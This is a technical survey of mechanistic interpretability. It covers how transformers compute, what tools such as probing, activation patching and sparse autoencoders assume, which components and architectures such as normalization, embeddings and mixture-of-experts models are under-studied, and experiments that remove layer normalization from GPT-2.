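# Which model components and architectures interpretability research neglects, and why

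## How language models are built and how researchers look inside them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Developers specify how a network learns, but they do not write the resulting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, and those numbers have no labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses the term mechanistic interpretability for work that examines how a model's internal computations relate to its behavior, rather than testing only its answers. Most of this work has focused on attention heads, toy models and small transformers, with much less on normalization layers, embeddings, expert routing and recurrent architectures. Understanding why requires knowing how these parts fit together and what assumptions about them are built into the usual tools.

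### From a token to a prediction

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The models researchers study most are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A dense transformer uses every parameter to process every token.

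A reader expects the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to end with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification and worked out much of how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, performs it. They chose the task because it uses ordinary English and can be solved with a simple procedure: list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task and reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, presumably under a stricter rule than giving the correct name a higher logit than the other name. It uses the task partly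 because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

The model looks up the vector for the last token, "to", in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result, 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, is the starting value of the residual stream. This is the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output.

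Each layer then does two things. Its attention block moves information between positions, using heads that work in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 small). A head computes a query from the current position and compares it with keys from that position and all earlier ones. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of "value" vectors from those positions. At "to", a head might put most of its weight on "Mary" and copy the name across. Information about Mary or John can reach this position only through attention.

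The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (these numbers are the neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Before either block reads the stream, a normalization layer rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at "to" once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces one logit per vocabulary token.

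### The additive rule

Neither block overwrites the stream. Each adds to it. Write e for the embedding at a position, and a₁ and f₁ for what the attention and feed-forward blocks of the first layer add there. After twelve layers the stream holds

h = e + a₁ + f₁ + a₂ + f₂ + … + a₁₂ + f₁₂

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their account of transformers on this sum and showed that each attention term splits into one term per head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 feed-forward layers and an embedding, so its final vector is the sum of 157 vectors. The same rule holds for larger models, such as the Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers.

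The rule matters because the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, and multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits as a sum with one contribution per component. A researcher can therefore divide the margin by which "Mary" beats "John" among the 157 terms. If each layer replaced the previous layer's output instead of adding to it, the sum would have only one term, from the last layer.

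The final normalization, however, sits between the sum and the unembedding. It divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the components' contributions add up exactly only if that number is held fixed. Textbook treatments tend to avoid this complication. Barez and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations for simplicity. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, omit both normalization and position embeddings because, they say, neither affects their discussion.

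Although the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, later outputs depend nonlinearly on earlier ones. Removing a head in layer 7 changes what a head in layer 9 reads, and therefore what it produces. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector partway up the stack changes the contributions of all later layers in ways researchers cannot predict from the sum. The sum correctly describes a finished run but is a poor guide to what would have happened in another, so researchers also need tools that intervene.

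### The tools and what each one assumes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's internal activations. For the Mary sentence, researchers could record the residual stream at the second "John" across many examples and train a probe to detect whether the name there has occurred before. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a simple linear probe that multiplies the stream at each token by a learned weight vector and averages the results. Such a probe assumes that the concept lies along one direction in the stream and that the researcher has picked the right place to look. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that the place can matter a lot. Its probes distinguish prompts that look like tests from those that look like real use, and in five of six models they worked best from the middle layers onward. In the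 sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the probe that read the last token fell to near chance after the first few layers. A successful probe can still mislead, because it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model, as *Undercurrent* (2026) notes, or it may detect information that the model never uses.

Direct logit attribution multiplies one component's output by the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", which estimates how much that component directly raised Mary's logit relative to John's. Wang and colleagues made a closely related measurement on three heads they called name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, counting from zero). The more strongly these heads attended to a name, the more their output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. The method assumes a fixed normalization scale. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their products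 were not properly scaled for this reason, but kept them because the corrections they tried were complicated and gave similar results. The method also measures only direct effects, so it attributes almost nothing to a head that works by redirecting other heads.

Activation patching catches such indirect effects. It replaces an internal value with one from another run and measures what changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

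1. Run the model on the clean prompt ("… John gave a drink to") and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt ("… Mary gave a drink to"), for which the right answer is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but insert one saved activation from the clean run, say the output of head 9.9 at the final "to".

The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes. To use invented numbers, if Mary leads by 3 in the clean run and trails by 3 in the corrupted one, and the patch brings the two names level, the score is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5. This would show that head 9.9's output at "to" carries enough information to undo half of the change, but not how the head got that information. It also wouldn't reveal anything that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a name. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress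 that the choice of corruption determines what the experiment tests. For example, replacing the second "John" with a third name, "Alice", tests how the model registers that a name has been repeated.

Researchers usually test many components in turn. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda patched the whole residual stream between two near-identical sentences, one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, only the patch at the second name restored the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved directly from that name to the final token.

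The result of patching also depends on its direction. Inserting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, while inserting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The answers can differ because models contain backup components. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, Mary's lead shrank by only 5% because other heads, previously inactive, took over the copying. Patching one head at a time therefore undercounts the heads that can do the job. Using the same kind of name swap as above, Zhang and Nanda detected just one of the three name movers. Patching also assumes that the inserted values could plausibly occur in the model. Zhang and Nanda suspect that corrupting a prompt with random noise violates this assumption, and they recommend swapping in similar words instead.

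A full sweep needs one run per component, which becomes expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates every patch at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each activation it computes

estimated effect = (clean value − corrupted value) × gradient of the score

and sums over the activation's entries. By Nanda's reckoning this is about 30,000 times cheaper for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. It assumes that the score responds in a straight line over the whole distance of the patch. Nanda found this decent for small pieces such as head outputs and bad for the entire residual stream. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, got better results from it than from the automated methods that existed then, so rough scores can still pick out the right parts. But Kramár, Lieberum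 and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that it can miss components that matter, notably where attention weights have saturated and the gradient is nearly flat. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinear steps downstream of the patch. Their correction, which adds a second-order term, cut the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

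The tools described so far either analyze the model's own parts or need a concept chosen in advance. Single neurons are often polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split an activation into many features, with only a few active at once, and to rebuild the activation from those few. With an eightfold expansion, the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's stream would become 6,144 features, one of which might mean "this name has appeared before". The method assumes that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, and they note that many extracted features may play no causal role.

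A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for the Mary sentence with 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads at the second "John" detect that the name is a repeat. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry that signal to the word "to". There it makes the name movers attend less to "John", and they copy "Mary". When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the lead "Mary" had over "John".

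The claim assumes that a task has a small, separable mechanism, and the evidence for this is mixed. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The gap was as large as 3.09, compared with an original score of 3.56. The circuit experiments also left the feed-forward layers, normalization layers and embeddings intact, yet a separate test found that the model could not do the task without the feed-forward layers after the first. The study therefore explains how 26 heads move names, but not how the other components the task depends on work.

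Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream to push its behavior in a chosen direction. For example, adding the average difference in activations between "John gave" and "Mary gave" prompts at the final token should tilt the answer toward "Mary". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* builds its steering vector from the same 16 pairs of prompts that define its probe. This approach assumes that a direction that reveals a concept also controls it, and that later layers respond in an orderly way. Adding a vector guarantees neither, so researchers have to test whether steering works. Even when it does, the mechanism may be unexpected. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that steering vectors act mostly through attention values, the content that heads copy between positions.

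### Three architectures that change the picture

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, such as DeepSeek-V3, splits its feed-forward layers into many small networks called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token, so the entries in the ledger vary by token. A state-space model, such as Mamba, has no attention. It stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size recurrent state that it updates at each token, so there are no attention weights to show that "to" drew on "Mary". A hybrid model mixes softmax-attention layers with recurrent or linear-attention layers, so the name can reach the last position through either kind of layer or both.

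## Which parts and architectures have been studied most

A model component or architecture counts as neglected if researchers have studied it little relative to how common it is in current models and how much of the computation it does. An architecture that nobody deploys is therefore not neglected, even if there are few papers on it.

A component's share of the computation depends on how it is measured. In GPT-2 small, the feed-forward layers hold about 46% of the parameters, the token embeddings 31% and the attention blocks 23%. The 25 normalization layers (two in each of the 12 transformer layers and one at the end) hold only 0.03%, but every attention and feed-forward block takes its input from the residual stream through one of them. Parameter count alone understates their role, so it also matters how many other parts depend on a component.

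### Which models researchers study

Keyword searches are a poor guide to interpretability research. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the term "mechanistic interpretability" mostly turned up papers on mechanistic explanations in medicine, such as a study of brain tumors, while the Web of Science database returned only 24 papers in all. Reviews that sort papers one by one are better, but each covers only part of the field.

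The most careful count of which models get studied covers research on grammar. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what transformers know about syntax, with 3,074 separate results and a cut-off of July 31, 2025. BERT, a transformer from Google, supplied 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together supplied 58%. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides of them, whereas GPT-type models predict what comes next from only the text so far. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT) supplied 62%, and all of them except GPT-2 belong to the BERT family.

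These figures describe the accumulated literature better than current work, because the number of papers peaked in 2022 and GPT-type models have dominated in the later years. Over the whole period, 59% of the studies looked only at models that read in both directions, 28% looked only at GPT-type models, and 13% compared the two. Graichen and colleagues excluded everything that was not a transformer, so the review can't be used to measure how little work there is on recurrent models. They classed 140 of the 337 articles as mechanistic, and only 19% of the studies intervened on a model to test cause and effect.

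For the wider field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states that the "vast majority" of mechanistic work had focused on three model families: convolutional image models, BERT-type text models and GPT-type text models. The paper cites examples of each but no numbers, so this is a judgment rather than a count. It still carries some weight because the paper's roughly thirty authors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities who did much of the work in question.

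Research focus had changed little by 2026. Barez and colleagues write that researchers developed and tested the surveyed methods mostly on transformers that generate text one token at a time. Circuit analysis began with a convolutional image model, InceptionV1, but researchers built the later tools for extracting features, editing models and finding circuits around residual streams, attention and feed-forward layers. They have since adapted some of these tools to state-space models, with what Barez and colleagues call varying success.

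How much the field focuses on language depends on how broadly one defines it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analyzed 617 papers on explaining AI models from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 46% included applications to images and 26% included applications to language. But the sample covers a much broader field than mechanistic interpretability, which was the subject of only 19% of the papers. A language model classified the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of just 25 answers, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

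### What the concentration produced

Studying the same few models has produced results. Barez and colleagues name three from the early work on language models: induction heads, the indirect-object circuit and the analysis of modular arithmetic in toy models.

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". At each position, a head in an early layer records the preceding token, so the position of "Sally" contains a record of "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head in a later layer matches the current token to that record, attends to "Sally" and copies it into the prediction.

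Induction heads appear suddenly during training, and researchers have linked them to a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Sharkey and colleagues describe that link as a correlation, while Sawant and Krejčí treat the heads as an explanation of the ability. Sawant and Krejčí also report a study that froze selected activations while a small model trained. The study traced this sudden change to three parts that developed gradually: one that copies the previous token, one that finds the match and one that copies the answer. Many induction heads formed side by side, and when the researchers removed the strongest, weaker ones took over with almost no loss of accuracy.

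The 26-head indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has become a standard test for new methods. Researchers have also tried to find the smallest model that can do the task. Sawant and Krejčí describe a version of the task that replaces ordinary English sentences with only names and markers. A transformer with one layer and two attention heads solved it perfectly. One head added up signals and the other suppressed wrong answers. The basic task therefore doesn't require 26 heads, and some of those in GPT-2 small presumably deal with the variety of real sentences or serve as backups.

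Modular arithmetic is addition that wraps around, as on a clock: 8 + 7 = 3 on a 12-hour dial. People would add the numbers and subtract 12. As Sharkey and colleagues recount, a small transformer instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. With numbers that wrap around at p, the score for a candidate answer c to a + b is roughly a sum of terms of the form

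cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

for several whole-number frequencies k. Each term is largest when c equals a + b on the dial. Wrong answers may also score well at one frequency, but they rarely do so at all of them, and the sum picks out the right one.

Even such small models have been hard to explain fully. Modular addition is an example of a group operation, a rule for combining elements that satisfies certain conditions. Barez and colleagues trace the research on networks trained on such operations. A 2023 paper proposed an algorithm to explain how these networks work, and a 2024 paper argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another. A 2025 paper found both accounts incomplete and offered a framework that covers both.

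### Which components researchers study

No one appears to have counted the whole field's papers by component. The closest available count comes from a table in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey on using interpretability to improve language models. The table gives each paper one tag for the main object it studies. Adding up its 233 entries gives these totals.

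| Main object of study | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 84 | 36% |
| Attention and feed-forward layers together | 37 | 16% |
| Attention alone | 36 | 15% |
| Individual neurons | 35 | 15% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 18 | 8% |
| Feed-forward layers alone | 12 | 5% |
| Token embeddings | 11 | 5% |

The largest category is the residual stream, which is not itself a component. Every component adds to it, so a paper that finds a useful direction there need not establish which component produced it. Feed-forward layers are not neglected by this tally. Their own category holds only 5% of papers, but neurons are parts of feed-forward layers, and all the categories that involve these layers total 84 papers, compared with 73 for attention. However, much of this work concerns single neurons rather than what a whole layer computes.

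Token embeddings have been studied even less relative to their size. They hold 31% of GPT-2 small's parameters (a smaller share in most larger models), but only 11 of the survey's papers (5%) cover them. Six of those are in the section on making models run faster, so even fewer study what embeddings represent.

The table in Zhang and colleagues' survey has no category for normalization layers, the unembedding or routers. They explain in a footnote that they leave normalization out of their equations, as high-level interpretability studies often do, to focus on how components add up. They restrict the survey to dense models and list router states and routing decisions as objects for future work. Components without a category may still have been studied. For example, a study of "super experts", whose removal badly damages a model, appears to be in the table under feed-forward layers.

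The way Zhang and colleagues chose papers also biases the tally. They found papers partly by searching for "Neuron", "Circuit" and "Sparse Autoencoder", which favors work on those subjects. They also selected for practical use, so a paper that only describes how normalization works would have been less likely to qualify. The order of the categories is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages, and the zeros partly reflect what the survey set out to cover.

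A benchmark is a smaller sample with clear boundaries. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a common test for interpretability methods, and describe any benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". *MIB* uses four existing language models, all dense transformers: Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. It also uses a fifth model, which they trained to contain a known circuit so that they could check whether methods find it.

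The benchmark's four tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and a set of school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the last two because researchers had not. GPT-2 small, the model that researchers know best, gets 92% on indirect object identification and at most 10% on any other task. A method that works on its circuit for indirect object identification may still fail on harder tasks in larger models. Circuits in the benchmark typically consist of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers.

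### What developers actually use

None of the four models in *MIB* is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, but the design is common among leading models. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found that the top ten models with disclosed architectures in the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's April 2026 rankings were all MoE models. This figure leaves out models from the many developers that keep their designs secret, and the rankings change often. Barez and colleagues also report that many modern language models use the design, with between 8 and 256 or more experts in a layer.

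*MIB* came out a year before that ranking, which only partly explains the contrast, because capable open MoE models such as Mixtral had been available since December 2023. Expert layers also meet the other half of the definition because they replace the feed-forward layers, which hold the largest share of the parameters even in GPT-2 small. MoE models are therefore the clearest case of neglect among the architectures. Research has begun to catch up, and Ye and colleagues studied six MoE models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. GPT-2 small is still used as a test subject, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*.

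Diffusion and looped language models have also received little study. A diffusion language model fills in many positions at once and refines them over several steps, instead of writing one token after another. Barez and colleagues note that many methods do not carry over directly because they take the next token, such as "yes" or "no" in reply to a harmful request, as the sign of what a model is doing. In early work, *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to these models, and *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines what changes inside an ordinary language model when developers retrain it to work by diffusion. Researchers have done more on diffusion models that produce images, where sparse autoencoder features can steer the output, but *DifFRACT* (2026) still describes that area as needing extensive research. Looped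 language models run the same layers several times before producing a token, so each attention head adds several terms to the residual stream instead of one. Neither Sharkey and colleagues nor Barez and colleagues include them in their lists of alternative architectures. For now, diffusion and looped models are less clear cases of neglect than MoE models, because far fewer of the leading language models use these designs.

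## Layer normalization

Every block reads the residual stream through a normalization layer, but researchers usually approximate these layers. Since 2024, several teams have removed the layers from working models, which makes it possible to measure the approximation's error.

### The formulas

Normalization keeps activations at a steady scale, which stabilizes training. The two common versions both act on the vector x at a single token position, which has d entries. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

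LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ and σ = √((1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε)

RMSNorm, which Llama models use, leaves out the mean and the shift:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r

where r = √((1/d) Σ xᵢ² + ε)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Most of this is linear, so researchers can fold it into the neighboring weights. Suppose the next block starts by multiplying its input by a matrix W and adding a bias b. Scaling the entries by γ and then applying W is the same as applying W with its columns scaled by γ. The shift β contributes a constant, Wβ, which researchers can add to b. Subtracting the mean is also a matrix multiplication, which removes the part of x along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that after this folding, both versions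 only divide a vector by its size.

That division cannot be folded into a fixed matrix, because LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute a new divisor for every token. If x doubles, its size doubles too and the output stays the same, whereas a fixed matrix would double its output. Batch normalization, an older method, can be folded because at inference time it divides by averages saved from training.

The divisor also links otherwise unrelated parts of the model. A head can weaken what a later block reads by increasing the stream's norm, even if it writes nothing that the block responds to. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that each component affects almost every later one in this way, which makes it hard to isolate a circuit.

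### Holding the divisor fixed

Researchers usually work around layer normalization's nonlinearity by recording the divisor from the model's own run and treating it as a constant. Normalization then becomes linear, so they can divide each component's output by the same number. Direct logit attribution relies on this workaround.

A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose one component adds (3, 0) to the residual stream and another adds (0, 4), so the stream holds (3, 4). With γ = 1 and ε ignored, RMSNorm divides this vector by √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.54, which gives about (0.85, 1.13). If the logit is the dot product of the normalized vector with (1, 0), it is about 0.85.

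With the divisor held at 3.54, the component (3, 0) gets a score of 0.85 and (0, 4) gets 0. Removing (0, 4) leaves the stream at (3, 0), which lowers the divisor to 2.12 and raises the logit from 0.85 to 1.41. The true direct effect of (0, 4) is therefore about −0.57, but the frozen method scores it as 0. This error is easy to miss because the scores still add up to the logit.

The true effects, however, do not sum to the logit. Removing (3, 0) takes the logit from 0.85 to 0, so its effect is 0.85, but the two effects sum to 0.28. Researchers who want scores that sum to the logit have to accept that those scores may not match what happens when they remove a component.

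The size of the error depends on how much of the stream's length a component contributes. If a component is orthogonal to the rest of the stream and accounts for a fraction q of its squared length, removing it multiplies every logit it does not write to by 1/√(1 − q). This factor is 1.67 in the example, where q is 0.64, but only 1.005 when q is 0.01. The approximation should therefore be worst for components that write large vectors in directions that barely affect the logits through the unembedding.

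### Removing normalization from GPT-2

Heimersheim built the approximation into the model. He replaced the divisor with one constant for nearly all tokens, which made the layer linear, and then fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it worked again. The constant was the average standard deviation across 16 text samples. The real value varies little from token to token, except at the first position and at the markers that separate documents, where it is so much larger that he used a second constant.

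Making the switch in every layer at once broke the model for good. Its loss, which is the average negative log of the probability it gives to the actual next token, either became undefined or stayed far above 20. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. Heimersheim therefore went one piece at a time, with about 490,000 tokens of text per training step. The best run went as follows:

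1. Fine-tune for 200 steps with all normalization in place.
2. Freeze the divisor in front of each feed-forward layer, from the first layer to the last, one every 20 steps.
3. Do the same for the input to each layer's attention queries and keys.
4. Do the same for the input to the attention values, one every 30 steps. This path was more sensitive, and treating it separately made training more stable.
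5. Freeze the final normalization, before the unembedding, at step 1,040.
6. Drop the second constant, first for the document markers and then for the first position, and stop at step 1,200.

The loss jumped after some of these changes, in some runs to around 20, and then recovered. On held-out text from OpenWebText, the web pages used for fine-tuning, the final model's loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned the same way with its normalization kept. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters, which is too much for a commercial product but acceptable for a research subject. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, was 29.5% against 30.0%, but this comparison means little because guessing gives 25%.

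Baroni and colleagues, a team that includes Heimersheim, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. They kept the order of removal but changed two things. They recalculated the average standard deviation during training and froze it only at the moment of removal, because it drifts. They also added an auxiliary loss, a penalty that pushes the vectors at all positions toward the same size:

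auxiliary loss = λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is the standard deviation at one position just before the final normalization, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and σ̂ is the average of σ over all positions except the first token and the document markers. The penalty makes the real divisors similar, which they must be for a single constant to replace them. An earlier version without the penalty worked on GPT-2 small but not on the larger models.

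The table gives the increase in loss relative to a control model that was fine-tuned for the same number of steps but kept its normalization. The filtered Pile excludes sequences with tokens that don't appear in OpenWebText.

| Model | Layers | OpenWebText | Filtered Pile | Full Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
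| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.127 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 127.8 |

A gap of 0.025 means the model gives the right token about 2.5% less probability on average. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. On familiar kinds of text, the gap is no larger for the bigger models, which is encouraging for further scaling, but on the full Pile it grows with model size and becomes extremely large in GPT-2 XL.

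Three sequences out of 10,000 caused the explosion, and GPT-2 XL's median loss on the Pile barely changed. In each, the problem began at a tab, page break or second line break immediately after a line break, in combinations that did not appear in the fine-tuning text. The loss on single tokens then climbed into the thousands or millions and stayed high for the rest of the sequence, even on ordinary words. Baroni and colleagues describe this as extreme overconfidence. A plausible cause is that, without normalization to limit the size of each block's input, one oversized vector can produce even larger ones in later layers, but they did not test this.

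The failure may come from the procedure more than from the missing layers. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed normalization from the same four models by fading it out everywhere at once. In the RMSNorm version of their method, each layer computes

g × (γ ⊙ x / r) + (1 − g) × c × (γ′ ⊙ x)

where c is a constant, γ′ starts as a copy of γ, and g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. Their GPT-2 XL without any normalization had a loss of 2.65 on the full Pile, close to the control's 2.47 and with no explosion. In exchange, its gap on OpenWebText was about twice as large as the one Baroni and colleagues got, 0.051 against 0.025.

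### Whether the tools work better without it

Baroni and colleagues used the new models to check direct logit attribution. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 text sequences, they compared the frozen-divisor score for the correct token's logit with the head's true direct effect. They calculated the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% in the fine-tuned control, and 0% in the model without normalization.

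The error is zero when the divisor is a constant because the two calculations are then identical. The 49% error is more informative because it applies to the ordinary GPT-2 small, on which researchers have used the method for years. Heimersheim argued in 2024 that freezing the divisor probably does not hide important behavior, because the model adapted to it so easily. That is hard to accept for the scores of individual heads when the error is half the effect size. However, the test covered only the logit of one token, and the error may be different for the gap between the logits of two tokens, such as "Mary" and "John", which most circuit studies measure.

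Layer normalization seemed an obvious source of error in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. Since rescaling the residual stream does not change the normalized output, the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero, and the estimate misses whatever part of a large patch lies in that direction. Nanda had called normalization "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this reason. Baroni and colleagues compared estimated and actual patching effects on 480 indirect-object sentences, patching the whole residual stream before each layer, where the method is known to do badly. Removing normalization did not improve the estimates, with an average improvement across layers of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082.

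The error probably comes from the nonlinear steps that remain, the softmax in attention and the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. This fits Zhang and Wang's finding that most of the error arises in nonlinear steps downstream of the patch. The experiment covers one task in one small model, but it is evidence against the idea that normalization is what makes gradient methods inaccurate.

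Removing LayerNorm more clearly helps with proofs about a model's behavior. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, wanted to state claims about circuits precisely enough for a solver, a program that proves a formula or finds a counterexample. He trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with simpler attention and activation functions and then removed all 25 LayerNorms, which raised the loss by 0.0087. The model trained for 5,000 extra steps during the removal, so the true increase may be somewhat larger.

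Without the final normalization, one token's logit lead over another is a linear function of the final vector. If an error changes each entry of that vector by at most ε, the lead can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two tokens' unembedding vectors. The first token is guaranteed to stay ahead exactly when its lead is larger than that. Somani used this to prove that a small circuit picks the right closing quotation mark on 1,280 prompts, even when the final vector is slightly off. But Somani built part of the circuit himself, replacing an attention head with a program that can be checked by hand, so the proof does not show how the original model closes quotations.

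### Confidence neurons

The strongest evidence that language models use the divisor comes from a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer. Researchers had noticed that these neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. This was odd because training penalizes large weights, so useless ones should shrink. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explained how these neurons work. Researchers also call them entropy neurons, after entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are.

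The explanation starts with the unembedding matrix, which turns the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's stream into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to split the matrix into 768 independent directions and measure how strongly it amplifies each one. The last dozen or so had singular values close to zero, even though the matrix has far more outputs than inputs. These directions form an effective null space, meaning the stream can change along them with almost no direct effect on any logit.

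Confidence neurons write almost entirely into this space. When one activates, it lengthens the stream, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and the logits move closer together. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the top token's probability falls. In the earlier example, if the reading along (1, 0) were one token's logit lead over its only rival, adding the component (0, 4) would lower that token's probability from 80% to 70%.

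Stolfo and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, once with the final layer norm's divisor free to change and once with it frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed a lot for six confidence neurons, and in some cases freezing the divisor removed all but a small fraction of the effect. Direct logit attribution, which always freezes the divisor, would give these neurons scores near zero.

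Stolfo and colleagues also studied what the neurons do. When a 100-token passage appears twice in a row, induction heads detect the repetition and GPT-2 small becomes very confident in its predictions. One neuron, number 2378 in the last layer, then becomes more active and reduces that confidence. When the researchers kept its activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large losses on confidently wrong ones.

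Similar neurons appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, so the mechanism is not specific to GPT-2. It also does not depend on LayerNorm, since LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which studies how these neurons affect whether a model relies on its prompt or on what it learned in training, applies the null-space analysis to more models. These neurons do not fully explain confidence, because according to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), base models and the chat models made from them have largely the same confidence neurons but differ markedly in confidence.

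Removing normalization disables these neurons, as expected. Baroni and colleagues found the same top three in GPT-2 Medium before and after removal, with the same large weights. In the original model, replacing all three with their averages lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. Doing the same in the model without normalization changed neither the entropy nor the loss.

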